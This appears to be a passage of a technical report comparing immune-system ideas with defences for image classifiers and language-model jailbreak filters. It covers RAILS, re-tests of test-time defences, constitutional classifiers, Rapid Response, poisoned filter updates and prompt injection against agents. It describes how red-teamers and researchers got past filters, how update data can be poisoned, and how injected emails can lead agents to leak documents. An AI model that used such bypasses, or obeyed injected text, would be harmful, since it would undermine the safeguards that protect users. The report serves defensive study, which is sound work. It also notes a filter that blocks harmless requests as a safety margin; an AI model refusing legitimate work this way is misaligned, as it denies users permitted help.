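Wang and colleagues distinguish between static learning, which finds a label for the present image, and adaptive learning, which prepares the system for future ones. The five steps above are static learning. RAILS can then discard the whole population and treat the next image as if it had never processed the first. An attacker who finds an altered image that fools RAILS can therefore use it again, and only the randomness in the breeding could change the result.

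For adaptive learning, RAILS stores the best-matching 25 per cent of the population as "memory data", which later searches for neighbours can use alongside the original training images. Wang and colleagues chose a looser match for memory than for the vote so that memory would cover variants of an attack as well as the attack itself. Schnaack and Nourmohammad use a model to give a similar reason for broad immune memory when microbes change moderately between infections.

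The researchers tested RAILS's memory on a small scale. They fed it some MNIST images (handwritten digits), collected 3,000 memory examples and added them to the training data, increasing it by 5 per cent. They then attacked 1,000 other images. Deep k-nearest neighbours classified 70.6 per cent of these correctly with the memory examples, up from 68.3 per cent without them. Its accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 98.5 per cent.

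The gain of 2.3 percentage points amounts to 23 images. The experiment compared only two conditions, with and without the memory data, so three thousand extra training examples made in some simpler way might have helped as much. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the images that produced the memory data were under attack, so the test doesn't clearly show that the system learned from earlier attacks.

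Static learning and memory affect the exposure window differently. Static learning lowers p, the attack success rate before a learned response, because it works from the first attack onwards. Only memory can make q, the rate after that response, lower than p. If every wrong label counts as a successful attack, memory reduced the rate in this test only slightly, from 31.7 to 29.4 per cent, a relative reduction of about 7 per cent.

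Memory could also make later classifications worse. Its examples keep the labels of their parents, and nothing checks whether those labels are right for the image that prompted them. If an attack makes RAILS classify a bird as an aeroplane, many of the stored examples will probably be bird-like pictures labelled "aeroplane". On attacked colour photographs, RAILS chose the wrong label almost half the time. LISYS relied on its human operator to prevent this kind of error. Wang and colleagues tested only one round of memory, on the easiest of their datasets, and left continuous learning for later work.

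### Accuracy and computing time

The main experiments used four image datasets: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The attacker could change every pixel value by up to a set limit, the attack's strength. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an attack of strength 8 can change each by about 3 per cent of the range, which is hard to see. The experiments allowed changes of up to 60 on MNIST, whose simple black-and-white digits are easier to defend.

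The table gives accuracy in per cent under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that refines its changes to the image in repeated small steps. DkNN stands for deep k-nearest neighbours.

| Dataset | Clean images, DkNN | Clean images, RAILS | Attacked images, DkNN | Attacked images, RAILS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.99 | 97.95 | 71.05 | 76.67 | 5.62 |
| SVHN | 93.18 | 90.62 | 35.70 | 48.26 | 12.56 |
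| CIFAR-10, 2020 preprint | 74.00 | 74.00 | 38.26 | 43.00 | 4.74 |
| CIFAR-10, journal version | 86.63 | 82.00 | 41.69 | 52.01 | 10.32 |
| CIFAR-100, journal version | 62.92 | 61.03 | 32.96 | 41.35 | 8.39 |

An ordinary network without either defence classified 1.01 per cent of the attacked MNIST images correctly and 1.66 per cent of those from SVHN. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues started with a network already trained on attacked images (adversarial training, which this report likens to a vaccine). They used attacks of strength 2 for this training in the preprint and strength 4 in the journal version, which probably explains much of the difference between the two CIFAR-10 rows.

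Wang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as small. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the journal version of RAILS mislabels 18 per cent of clean images, about a third more than the 13.4 per cent mislabelled by deep k-nearest neighbours. If all mistakes are equally bad, RAILS makes fewer overall only when attackers have altered more than about 31 per cent of the images it receives. Few classifiers face nearly that many altered images, although a defender who fears one particular error, such as a misread road sign, might still accept more mistakes on clean images.

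RAILS is also slow for an image classifier. On a single graphics processor, it took just under 0.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, with a population size of 100 and 20 generations. A stream of 30 images a second could therefore need three processors. The researchers propose running the breeding in parallel or approximating it mathematically. They also propose stopping early, since most images settle in fewer than five generations.

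In the journal version, Wang and colleagues tried eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network in this table is the adversarially trained one, and the figures are again percentage accuracy.

| Attack | Ordinary network | DkNN | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with a limit on each pixel | 32.57 | 41.69 | 52.01 |
| PGD, with a limit on the total change | 20.30 | 24.64 | 35.10 |
| Fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack | 48.52 | 53.46 | 59.70 |
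| Square Attack, which sees only the classifier's scores | 53.70 | 71.30 | 74.50 |
| Boundary Attack, which sees only the final label | 37.81 | 64.20 | 70.60 |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks | 30.26 | 41.77 | 52.84 |
| Adversarial patch, a disturbance confined to part of the image | 31.14 | 42.70 | 53.50 |
| ASK-Attack, aimed at the search for neighbours | 34.21 | 37.80 | 45.50 |

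RAILS had the highest accuracy in every row. The last row is the most informative, because ASK-Attack is the only attack described as aimed at a step of RAILS itself. It did slightly less damage to the ordinary network than PGD at the same strength, but it left RAILS 6.5 points less accurate than PGD did. RAILS still led deep k-nearest neighbours by 7.7 points. However, ASK-Attack targets only the first step, and an attack that also accounted for the breeding and the vote might reduce accuracy further.

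### Does RAILS have a fast layer?

Wang and colleagues call RAILS the first defence of its kind to build on the adaptive immune system. They say earlier immune-inspired defences for deep networks copied only innate immunity. Elhaj made nearly the opposite complaint about older artificial immune systems. The two accounts conflict partly because Wang and colleagues count negative selection as an innate mechanism, although it copies part of adaptive immunity.

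The nearest thing to a fast layer in RAILS is an optional first stage called sensing, which decides whether an image looks suspicious enough to need the full process. It compares the network's own prediction with the labels of the image's nearest neighbours at one layer, on the assumption that the two usually agree for a clean image. If F_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, and v_c is the share of neighbours in that class, the threat score is

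−Σ F_c log v_c.

Suppose the network is 90 per cent sure of "bird" and gives the other 10 per cent to "aeroplane". If eight of ten neighbours are birds and two are aeroplanes, the score is about 0.36. If two are birds and eight are aeroplanes, it is about 1.47. With the researchers' threshold of 0.4, the first image would get the network's own answer and the second would go through the full process.

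At that threshold, sensing caught 95 per cent of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 56 per cent of clean images. These false positives are fairly harmless, since they only add computing time. Sensing let roughly four in ten clean images skip the breeding and lowered accuracy on attacked images by only 0.2 points. It didn't restore any of the accuracy that RAILS loses on clean images. Wang and colleagues left the stage out of their main results.

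Sensing is fixed in advance and general, as an innate layer should be, but it only sorts images. If it misses an attack, the underlying network has to classify the image without further help. The adversarially trained network is a better candidate for an innate layer, because it resists some attacks by itself and needs no extra time. If it counts as one, the CIFAR-10 version of RAILS has two layers, although the researchers present the network as the model to be defended.

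RAILS does not need a fast response because it gives no answer until the breeding has finished, so no image goes undefended. A delay of a tenth of a second is acceptable for many uses. Static learning imitates adaptive immunity within a single image, but it retains nothing afterwards. Over a series of attacks it therefore behaves like an innate layer, responding to the hundredth attack just as it did to the first.

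### A network that corrects its internal states

Another defence adjusts the network's computations as it processes an image, without changing the image itself. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, cite the immune system as the best-known example of self-healing, but they took their method from chip design. Some chips contain sensors that monitor their performance and circuits that correct small manufacturing faults.

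Chen and colleagues first train an extra component on clean images, so that it learns what the network's internal states normally look like at each layer. When a new image arrives, this component measures how far each state lies from the normal ones. The system then calculates corrections that bring the states closer to normal before the network gives its answer. It chooses each correction u to keep

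½‖f(x + u)‖² + (c/2)‖u‖²

small, added up over all the layers. Here x is the internal state and f measures its distance from the normal states. The second term discourages large corrections, and c sets how strongly.

As a simplified example, suppose that the normal states lie along a line and an attack pushes the state 3 units away from the line and 1 unit along it. If the layers themselves do not stretch the disturbance, the system multiplies the part away from the line by c/(1 + c) at every layer. With c = 1, the 3 units shrink to 1.5 after one layer and 0.75 after two. The 1 unit along the line never shrinks, because every state on the line looks normal. The method therefore protects only against disturbances that make the network's internal states look unusual.

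On CIFAR-10, the corrections raised the accuracy of one standard network under AutoAttack from 0 to 63.89 per cent, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 94.71 to 92.81 per cent. In this experiment the attacker had full access to the original network but knew nothing about the corrections.

The system calculates new corrections for each image, but it learns only from clean data and stores nothing from the attacks it encounters, so it is an elaborate innate layer in this report's terms.

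### The re-test of nine defences

RAILS and the self-healing network are test-time defences, meaning that they do some extra search or adjustment for each input after training. A static defence, such as an adversarially trained network, applies the same fixed calculation to every input. Researchers often call test-time defences "adaptive", whether or not they learn from attacks.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences. Some clean up the image before classifying it, and others adjust the network or its internal states. The table shows percentage accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives computing time as a multiple of the time the same network takes without the defence.

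| Defence | Originally reported | Re-tested | Same network without the defence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equation-based layer | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2 |
| Closed-loop control | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59 |
| Counter-attack on the image | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46 |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8 |
| Self-supervised clean-up | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518 |
| Clean-up after latent-distribution training | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4 |
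| AID-purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40 |
| Reversal using natural image structure | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407 |
| Score-based clean-up | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176 |

The attack strength was 8, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2. Five of the defences started from an already robust network. None improved on that network, and four scored below it. The other four improved weak networks, but the largest gain, from 0 to 33.7 per cent, still left the network well below the static ones in the same table, which scored between 49 and 67 per cent.

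The evidence that these defences fail to help is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. Croce and colleagues mostly used 1,000 images, and three of the four apparent losses are of two points or less, which could be partly chance. The AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is harder to attribute to chance. In a few cases they had to reconstruct a defence or change its settings. For instance, they ran the reversal method on images in groups of 50 instead of 512, which they acknowledged might have weakened it.

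The reported and re-tested figures differ largely because the two kinds of test measure different things. A classifier is robust on an image if no permitted change to that image produces a wrong label. A test can try only some of those changes, so when it finds none that works, the attack may simply have been poor. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of images the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change, and a better attack may lower the measured figure.

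Test-time defences are especially good at weakening attacks. Many of the original tests prepared attacked images against the underlying network, then used them on the defended one. The defence can disrupt these attacks simply by changing the calculation, even if other, equally small changes to the images would still fool the defended network. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for those changes.

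The anti-adversary defence is the clearest example. It adjusts each image to make the network more confident in the label it has already chosen. Apart from rare rounding effects, this cannot turn a wrong label into a right one, so the defence cannot add robustness. Yet its reported accuracy was 79.2 per cent, because the added confidence hid the small differences in score that many attacks use to find a wrong label. Croce and colleagues then tried an attack that relies only on the final label, and the defended and undefended networks were both 66.6 per cent accurate.

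The testing software sometimes made defences look stronger than they were. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the network it is attacking. If a tester runs it on a robust network and then passes its output to a defended version of that network, most of the "attacked" images are unaltered. In tests of the reversal method, this made AutoAttack, which is meant to be a severe test, appear weaker than simpler attacks.

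Croce and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of each defence, which real attackers may lack. A defender could reasonably value protection against less informed attackers, who may be the majority. But this protection lasts only while the defence stays secret, and the anti-adversary case shows that an attacker sometimes needs no inside knowledge. If a defence works only against attackers who don't know about it, its developers should say so when they report its accuracy.

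Croce and colleagues suggested that heavy computation could still become an advantage if the attacker had to do even more of it than the defender. An attack that needs 10,000 attempts on one image would take about 17 minutes against a defence that needs 0.1 seconds per attempt. That would discourage casual attackers but would hardly deter a determined one with several processors.

### Self-healing and RAILS in light of the re-test

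The closed-loop control defence in the table, published in 2021, is the direct forerunner of the same three researchers' self-healing network. They reported 50 per cent accuracy under attack and argued that attacks designed to account for the defence were infeasible. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the system because no trained version was available, and measured 34.5 per cent accuracy under an attack that ignored the defence's corrections. An attack that accounted for the corrections reduced accuracy to 9.5 per cent, and a stronger attack of the same kind reduced it to 5.6 per cent.

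The 2022 version has a better model of normal internal states, so this result doesn't establish how it would perform. But its headline figure of 63.89 per cent comes from a test in which the attacker didn't know about the corrections. The same kind of test had made the earlier version look stronger than it was, so the figure is best read as a measure of protection against uninformed attackers.

RAILS was not among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested or the 14 others they only listed, so their findings apply to it only by analogy. But it shares the features that made the others hard to evaluate. It runs a repeated search for every image, it uses random changes, and its selection and voting steps give a standard attack little indication of which way to change the image.

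Some of the attacks used to test RAILS were also short. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ran PGD for 10 steps, Square Attack for 30 and Boundary Attack for at most 500. The label-only attack on the anti-adversary defence used up to 10,000 queries. More steps might have lowered the accuracy of RAILS, and perhaps that of the methods it was compared with.

Another reason for caution is that the AutoAttack score for RAILS is probably too high. RAILS scored slightly higher against AutoAttack (52.84 per cent) than against PGD (52.01 per cent), although AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD. Croce and colleagues saw the same pattern where the software had passed clean images through. The cause may be different here, because on CIFAR-100 the ordinary network also did better against AutoAttack than against PGD, which suggests that AutoAttack was running below its usual strength in these experiments.

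RAILS might also hold up better than some of the nine. Unlike the anti-adversary method, it can overturn the network's decision, because its vote depends on real training images from every class. It also stayed clearly ahead of deep k-nearest neighbours when the attack targeted the first step they share.

But static networks with no test-time defence are a more demanding comparison than deep k-nearest neighbours. In the re-test, they scored 53.9, 59.4, 63.0 and 66.6 per cent at strength 8, mostly under longer attacks than RAILS faced. RAILS scored 52.01 per cent. The static networks were generally larger, and some had extra training data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to RAILS. Wang and colleagues argue that RAILS doesn't compete with robust training, because it can be added to any network, including a robust one. However, the five defences that Croce and colleagues tested on robust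 networks were also supposed to make those networks more robust, and none did. The CIFAR-10 network under RAILS had trained on attacks only half as strong as those in the test, which left more room for improvement than training on full-strength attacks would have.

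## Retraining jailbreak filters after a few examples

Immune memory has received more work in language models than it did in RAILS. Developers retrain a filter on jailbreaks that got past it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. It normally comes from the user, unlike a prompt injection, which usually reaches the model in an email or web page that someone else wrote.

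Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a subject. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that worked on only one would be of little use.

### The standing filter

A model's first protection is its own training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adds a filter that checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds it:

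1. Developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone to acquire restricted chemicals.
2. A language model with no training to refuse writes large numbers of questions of both kinds, along with answers.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
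4. The developers train two classifiers on the results. One scores the user's prompt. The other scores the answer as it appears, estimating after each word or part of a word how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The invented attacks serve as a vaccine. Once deployed, the filter works as an innate layer, since it covers a broad class of content and doesn't change in response to attacks. Sharma and colleagues compare their defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice can cover the holes in another, and don't use the immune analogy.

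The researchers measured what each layer of defence added, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to these prompts only about 16 per cent of the time, probably because many attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that the meaning changed. Training the model to refuse reduced the rate only to about 14 per cent. The prompt classifier cut it to 2 per cent, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5 per cent.

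### Thousands of hours of attempted break-ins

Those prompts came from a red-teaming exercise, in which a developer invites people to attack its system. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

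Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, by Sharma and colleagues' estimate, and sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

However, this prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, a rise of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The second version blocked over 95 per cent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. The impressive red-teaming result came from the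 prototype, and human red-teamers did not attack the second version in this study.

Anthropic later opened a related version to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the filter on the first question, and four of them got past it on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. A good filter can evidently make a universal jailbreak slow to find, but a determined attacker may still find one.

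### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had exposed weaknesses in scoring the prompt and the answer separately. They replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with its prompt. This used about 50 per cent more compute than the earlier pair, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

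The researchers solved this by checking traffic in two stages. The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which takes numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. This takes almost no extra computation. To stop a single odd word from setting off the probe, they trained it on scores averaged over 16 consecutive words or parts of words.

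The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, a classifier built from a small Claude model. For that traffic, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the two works better than using either alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. The first stage resembles the sensing stage of RAILS, where a false positive only adds some computation. Neither stage learns from the attacks it processes, so both belong to the innate layer.

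The table compares four systems. A serious breach is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Red-team attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038 |
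| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The final system's clearest advantage is that it is about 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the earlier pair, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average, but there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none.

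The reduction in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the earlier pair of classifiers, as rebuilt for the new tests, refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from changes other than the new design, such as where the developers set the threshold.

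Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Rapid Response

The adaptive layer comes into use once a jailbreak has succeeded. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the observation that attackers had broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of their release. Instead of trying to build a filter that nobody can break, they propose to watch for successful jailbreaks and block similar ones quickly. They present this as an alternative to fixed defences and don't compare it to immunity, but it has the main parts of an adaptive response:

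1. A monitoring system finds a jailbreak that has already worked.
2. A language model writes variants of it, which apply the same trick to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The developer uses the original and its variants to update the filter.

B cells also multiply and mutate after an infection, but here the variants imitate the attack. The filter trains on them to learn what the attack's many possible forms have in common.

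Peng and colleagues compared five ways of carrying out the third step.

| Method | What it does with the jailbreaks and variants |
|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the filter, which is itself a language model, on the attacks and on harmless prompts |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns, then blocks any prompt that matches one |
| Embedding | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and fits a simple statistical classifier to separate attacks from harmless prompts |
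| Guard few-shot | Leaves the filter as it is, but shows it the five stored attacks most similar to each new prompt |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt, written to make the main model resist the attack |

To test them, the researchers built a benchmark from six published jailbreak strategies. Some disguise the request, some lead up to it over several messages, and some use another language model to keep rewriting it until it works. The strategies targeted three language models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct), each behind the same filter, Llama Guard 2, which checks only the user's prompt.

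Peng and colleagues gave the defence one or more successful examples of each strategy, and the variant generator made up to 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate them. They then tested the defence against the same strategies applied to new harmful requests, and against an unseen, altered version of each strategy, to simulate attackers who modify a jailbreak after a developer blocks it.

### What one example can teach

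Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions, averaged over the three models. For example, a 240-fold cut would reduce a 24 per cent success rate to 0.1 per cent, and a 15-fold cut would reduce it to 1.6 per cent.

The other methods also lowered the success rate, and most improved with more examples. Regex came closest on the original strategies, reducing the rate more than 15-fold after one example, but both it and the embedding method lost far more of their effect on the altered versions. Guard few-shot lost less, and the defence prompt sometimes did better on altered attacks than on the originals.

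Much of the success of guard fine-tuning comes from the variants. In a test with one example per strategy, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 per cent of the time when the filter was trained without variants, and about 1.3 per cent of the time when it was trained with the most variants. Peng and colleagues repeated the original examples until both training sets were the same size, so the benefit came from the variety of the examples.

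Variants helped the other methods less. They roughly halved the attack success rate against regex and the embedding method, and made little difference to the defence prompt. Without variants, the defence prompt had outperformed both regex and guard fine-tuning. The attack success rate against guard fine-tuning was also about 40 per cent lower with the most capable generator than with the least capable, although it did not fall steadily in between.

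Some of the variants were faulty. One was meant to ask for something dangerous but instead asked how to build a device to warn a community of an emergency. A filter trained on it learns to treat a harmless request as an attack, much as RAILS can store a picture of a bird under the label "aeroplane". A few such errors among thousands of examples may do little damage, but they could add to false positives.

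Guard fine-tuning raised refusals of harmless prompts only slightly. The researchers had set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. The harmless training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that they also used for testing, and they acknowledge that training on it probably explains part of the result. A filter could do well on ordinary conversations and still block too many specialised questions that resemble the attacks.

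The benchmark gave the defence at least one example of every attack strategy, so the results don't show how well it would handle a new one. The altered versions were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep probing the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew how the update worked might design attacks to get around it.

### Why text patterns miss altered attacks

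A regular expression, or regex, describes a pattern of characters. One written for spam might match "free prize" with any number of spaces between the words. It would miss "fr3e prize" and "a gift at no cost", which means the same thing in different words. A programmer can extend the pattern to cover each new spelling, but there are too many ways to say the same thing to list them all.

In the benchmark, a language model wrote a pattern for each jailbreak and each variant, and had up to five attempts to make it match the attack without matching known harmless prompts. This encourages patterns that fit the attack closely. Several of the altered strategies used misspellings, inserted characters or a different code, which changed the details that such patterns rely on. A language model trained on hundreds of variants can learn more general features, such as a false context set up for the request,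 which often remain when the wording changes. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits how the methods work.

It also matches Schnaack and Nourmohammad's finding that broad immune memory works better under moderate change. Regexes may still be useful as a stopgap, because someone can read a pattern, see why it blocked a harmless prompt and delete it. That is much harder with something a neural network has learned. Anthropic lists filters of this kind among the extra defences it might add if jailbreaks became too easy.

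### Where the time goes

The "Rapid Response" benchmark measures how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours it takes. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can recognise a harmful answer, but only after the user has received it. A careful check might be too slow or expensive to run on every answer as it appears, especially if a person has to do it. Their experiments replaced this check with another language model, which labelled the attacks that had succeeded.

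Anthropic's report describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming, split into an earlier and a later half. Training the filter on variants of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 to 0.53 per cent, about 20-fold. This test is more realistic than the benchmark because the later attacks were written by people who were still looking for ways past the filter. But they were attacking the old filter, so the test doesn't show how they would have responded to the new one.

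| Part of the response delay | In the benchmark | Time stated by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Assumed | None given |
| Generating variants and training | Carried out but not timed | 30–40 minutes |
| Checking | Attack success and refusals measured, but not the time taken | 1–2 hours |
| Release | Left out | Days in some cases |

Creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes, which probably includes generating the variants, although Anthropic doesn't say so. The company says it can often resolve a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. An attack that exposes a deeper flaw may require a new kind of defence, which would take weeks or months.

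Learning and checking together take less than three hours, which is at most about 11 per cent of a one-day response and about 1 per cent of a ten-day response, so faster training would hardly shorten the exposure window. Developers would gain more by releasing updates sooner and noticing attacks earlier, particularly if the 1 to 10 days are counted only from when they find out about the jailbreak.

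Anthropic has several ways of detecting jailbreaks. Monitoring classifiers search past conversations. They don't have to keep up with a live answer, so they can be larger and more accurate than the filter. Outside companies watch public forums and black markets. When the 2025 report appeared, a standing bug bounty paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. One stated aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to test whether the monitoring detects participants' attacks, which could in principle show how long detection takes.

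Peng and colleagues also consider early detection essential. They argue that bounties and monitoring work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use the same techniques as attackers. For the later parts of the delay, they recommend clear internal procedures, along with automated testing and release. An attacker who finds an unusual technique and keeps it secret could go undetected for much longer, even if the developer can retrain its filter quickly.

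### When a delay is acceptable

Rapid response always allows some attacks to succeed, since it needs at least one to learn from. Peng and colleagues say that relying on it alone may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. It suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs to keep using the jailbreak for a long time. It also works better if people first use a new jailbreak for something minor, such as making the model swear, because the developer may then notice it before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

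Anthropic relies on a similar argument. In its report, it assumes that someone using a model to help build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In 2025, the company expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Whether this forecast holds depends on both the response time and how often new jailbreaks appear. A new jailbreak could appear every 5 to 10 days without breaking the limit if each stayed open for one day, but only every 50 to 100 days if each stayed open for ten.

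The forecast is reassuring only if attackers need continuous access to the model. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might quickly obtain a useful plan and carry it out later without the model, but left such cases out of its main analysis because it considers them less likely. If that judgement is wrong, even a one-day window could matter a great deal.

A more recent case shows how an update can inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong computer-security skills, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the company considered the bypass minor. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

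The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. In the 2025 test, retraining similarly raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic believed it could reduce them by adding more harmless biology to the training data. For Fable 5, it sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that users whose requests were wrongly flagged could still get an answer. This resembles the way pH slows suspicious programs instead of stopping them.

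The model was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July because Anthropic suspended access in response to a US government export-control order. It restored access after the government lifted the order. The length of the outage is therefore weak evidence of how fast Anthropic can retrain a filter.

Fable 5's filter also deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A bypass may then expose only harmless or low-risk answers. In the formula for the exposure window, a wider margin lowers p, the early success rate, if only seriously harmful answers count as successes. But the margin also blocks legitimate users' requests every day, even when nobody has found a new jailbreak.

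Anthropic has also begun to match the speed of its response to the severity of the jailbreak. Its draft five-level scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. For the most severe class, the company says it will begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. These measures could shorten the time it takes to detect jailbreaks and release protections, but they are commitments and don't yet provide a measured response time.

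### Poisoned updates

Attackers can influence what a filter learns if it trains on their prompts. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples added through the update process, making up 1 per cent of the training data, could cause a filter to flag up to 100 per cent of targeted harmless inputs and, in other tests, to miss up to 96 per cent of harmful requests.

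The researchers tested two countermeasures. In the first, a language model screened each reported jailbreak before the generator wrote variants of it. The screen missed about 10 per cent of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. Losing a few clean examples usually does little harm, but it could matter if one of them were the only known example of a new attack. The second countermeasure was to remove the poisoned part of each flagged example and keep the rest, but this often left either nothing or traces of the poison.

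The other countermeasure was to generate the variants with a model trained to resist prompt injection. In the one test reported, this reduced false positives on the targeted subject from 98 per cent to zero. Huang and colleagues caution that their attacks were fixed in advance and that an attack designed with the defence in mind might do better, since other researchers had already defeated the same model and similar screens.

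They conclude that a rapid-response system cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulated training data all at once. Their experiments show that confirming an attack is real, as the human operator of LISYS did, is not enough to make it safe to learn from. But the experiments don't rule out a system that does all three, and the second countermeasure gives some reason to hope that better tools could ease the conflict.

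The check before release is another chance to catch a poisoned update. Testing the new filter on ordinary conversations should reveal a general rise in false positives, but could easily miss damage confined to one subject or one company's name. A wider set of tests would find more of this damage, but would take longer and so leave the model exposed to the new jailbreak for longer.

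## AgentAntibody, a defence that learns from missed prompt injections

*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) describes a defence that learns separately for each user of an AI agent, whereas a developer who retrains a jailbreak filter changes it for every user at once. The defence keeps a library of short attack descriptions, called antibodies, and adds one when the user reports an attack that got through. The library can start empty or with a vaccine, a few antibodies that people have written in advance. The researchers tested both versions on the same attacks, so their results show fairly directly what built-in protection adds to learning.

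### When the harmful action fits the task

An indirect prompt injection reaches the agent through something it reads for the user, such as a stranger's email. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same form and has no reliable way to tell which parts it should follow. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, treats this as a weakness in how such agents are built that no single fix will remove.

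Many defences look for a conflict between the user's request and the agent's next action, as when an agent asked for a summary starts forwarding the address book. Weng and colleagues add a harder case with no such conflict. Suppose the user tells the agent to handle incoming requests for a financial report. The user expects to be consulted before internal documents leave the company, but never thought to say so. When someone at another company emails to ask for a copy, sending it without checking seems to be what the user asked for.

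Weng and colleagues call an unstated limit of this kind a latent boundary. Another user might be happy for the report to go out, so a developer can't write one rule for everybody.

Incomplete instructions are common, at least in tests of agents. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, has 60 shopping, software-project and everyday user tasks in which the agent has to revise its plans as it works. *AutoDojo* (2026), another such benchmark, sorts these tasks by how much they leave open. Only 18 specify everything, while 30 leave out details of the action and 12 leave the choice of action to the agent.

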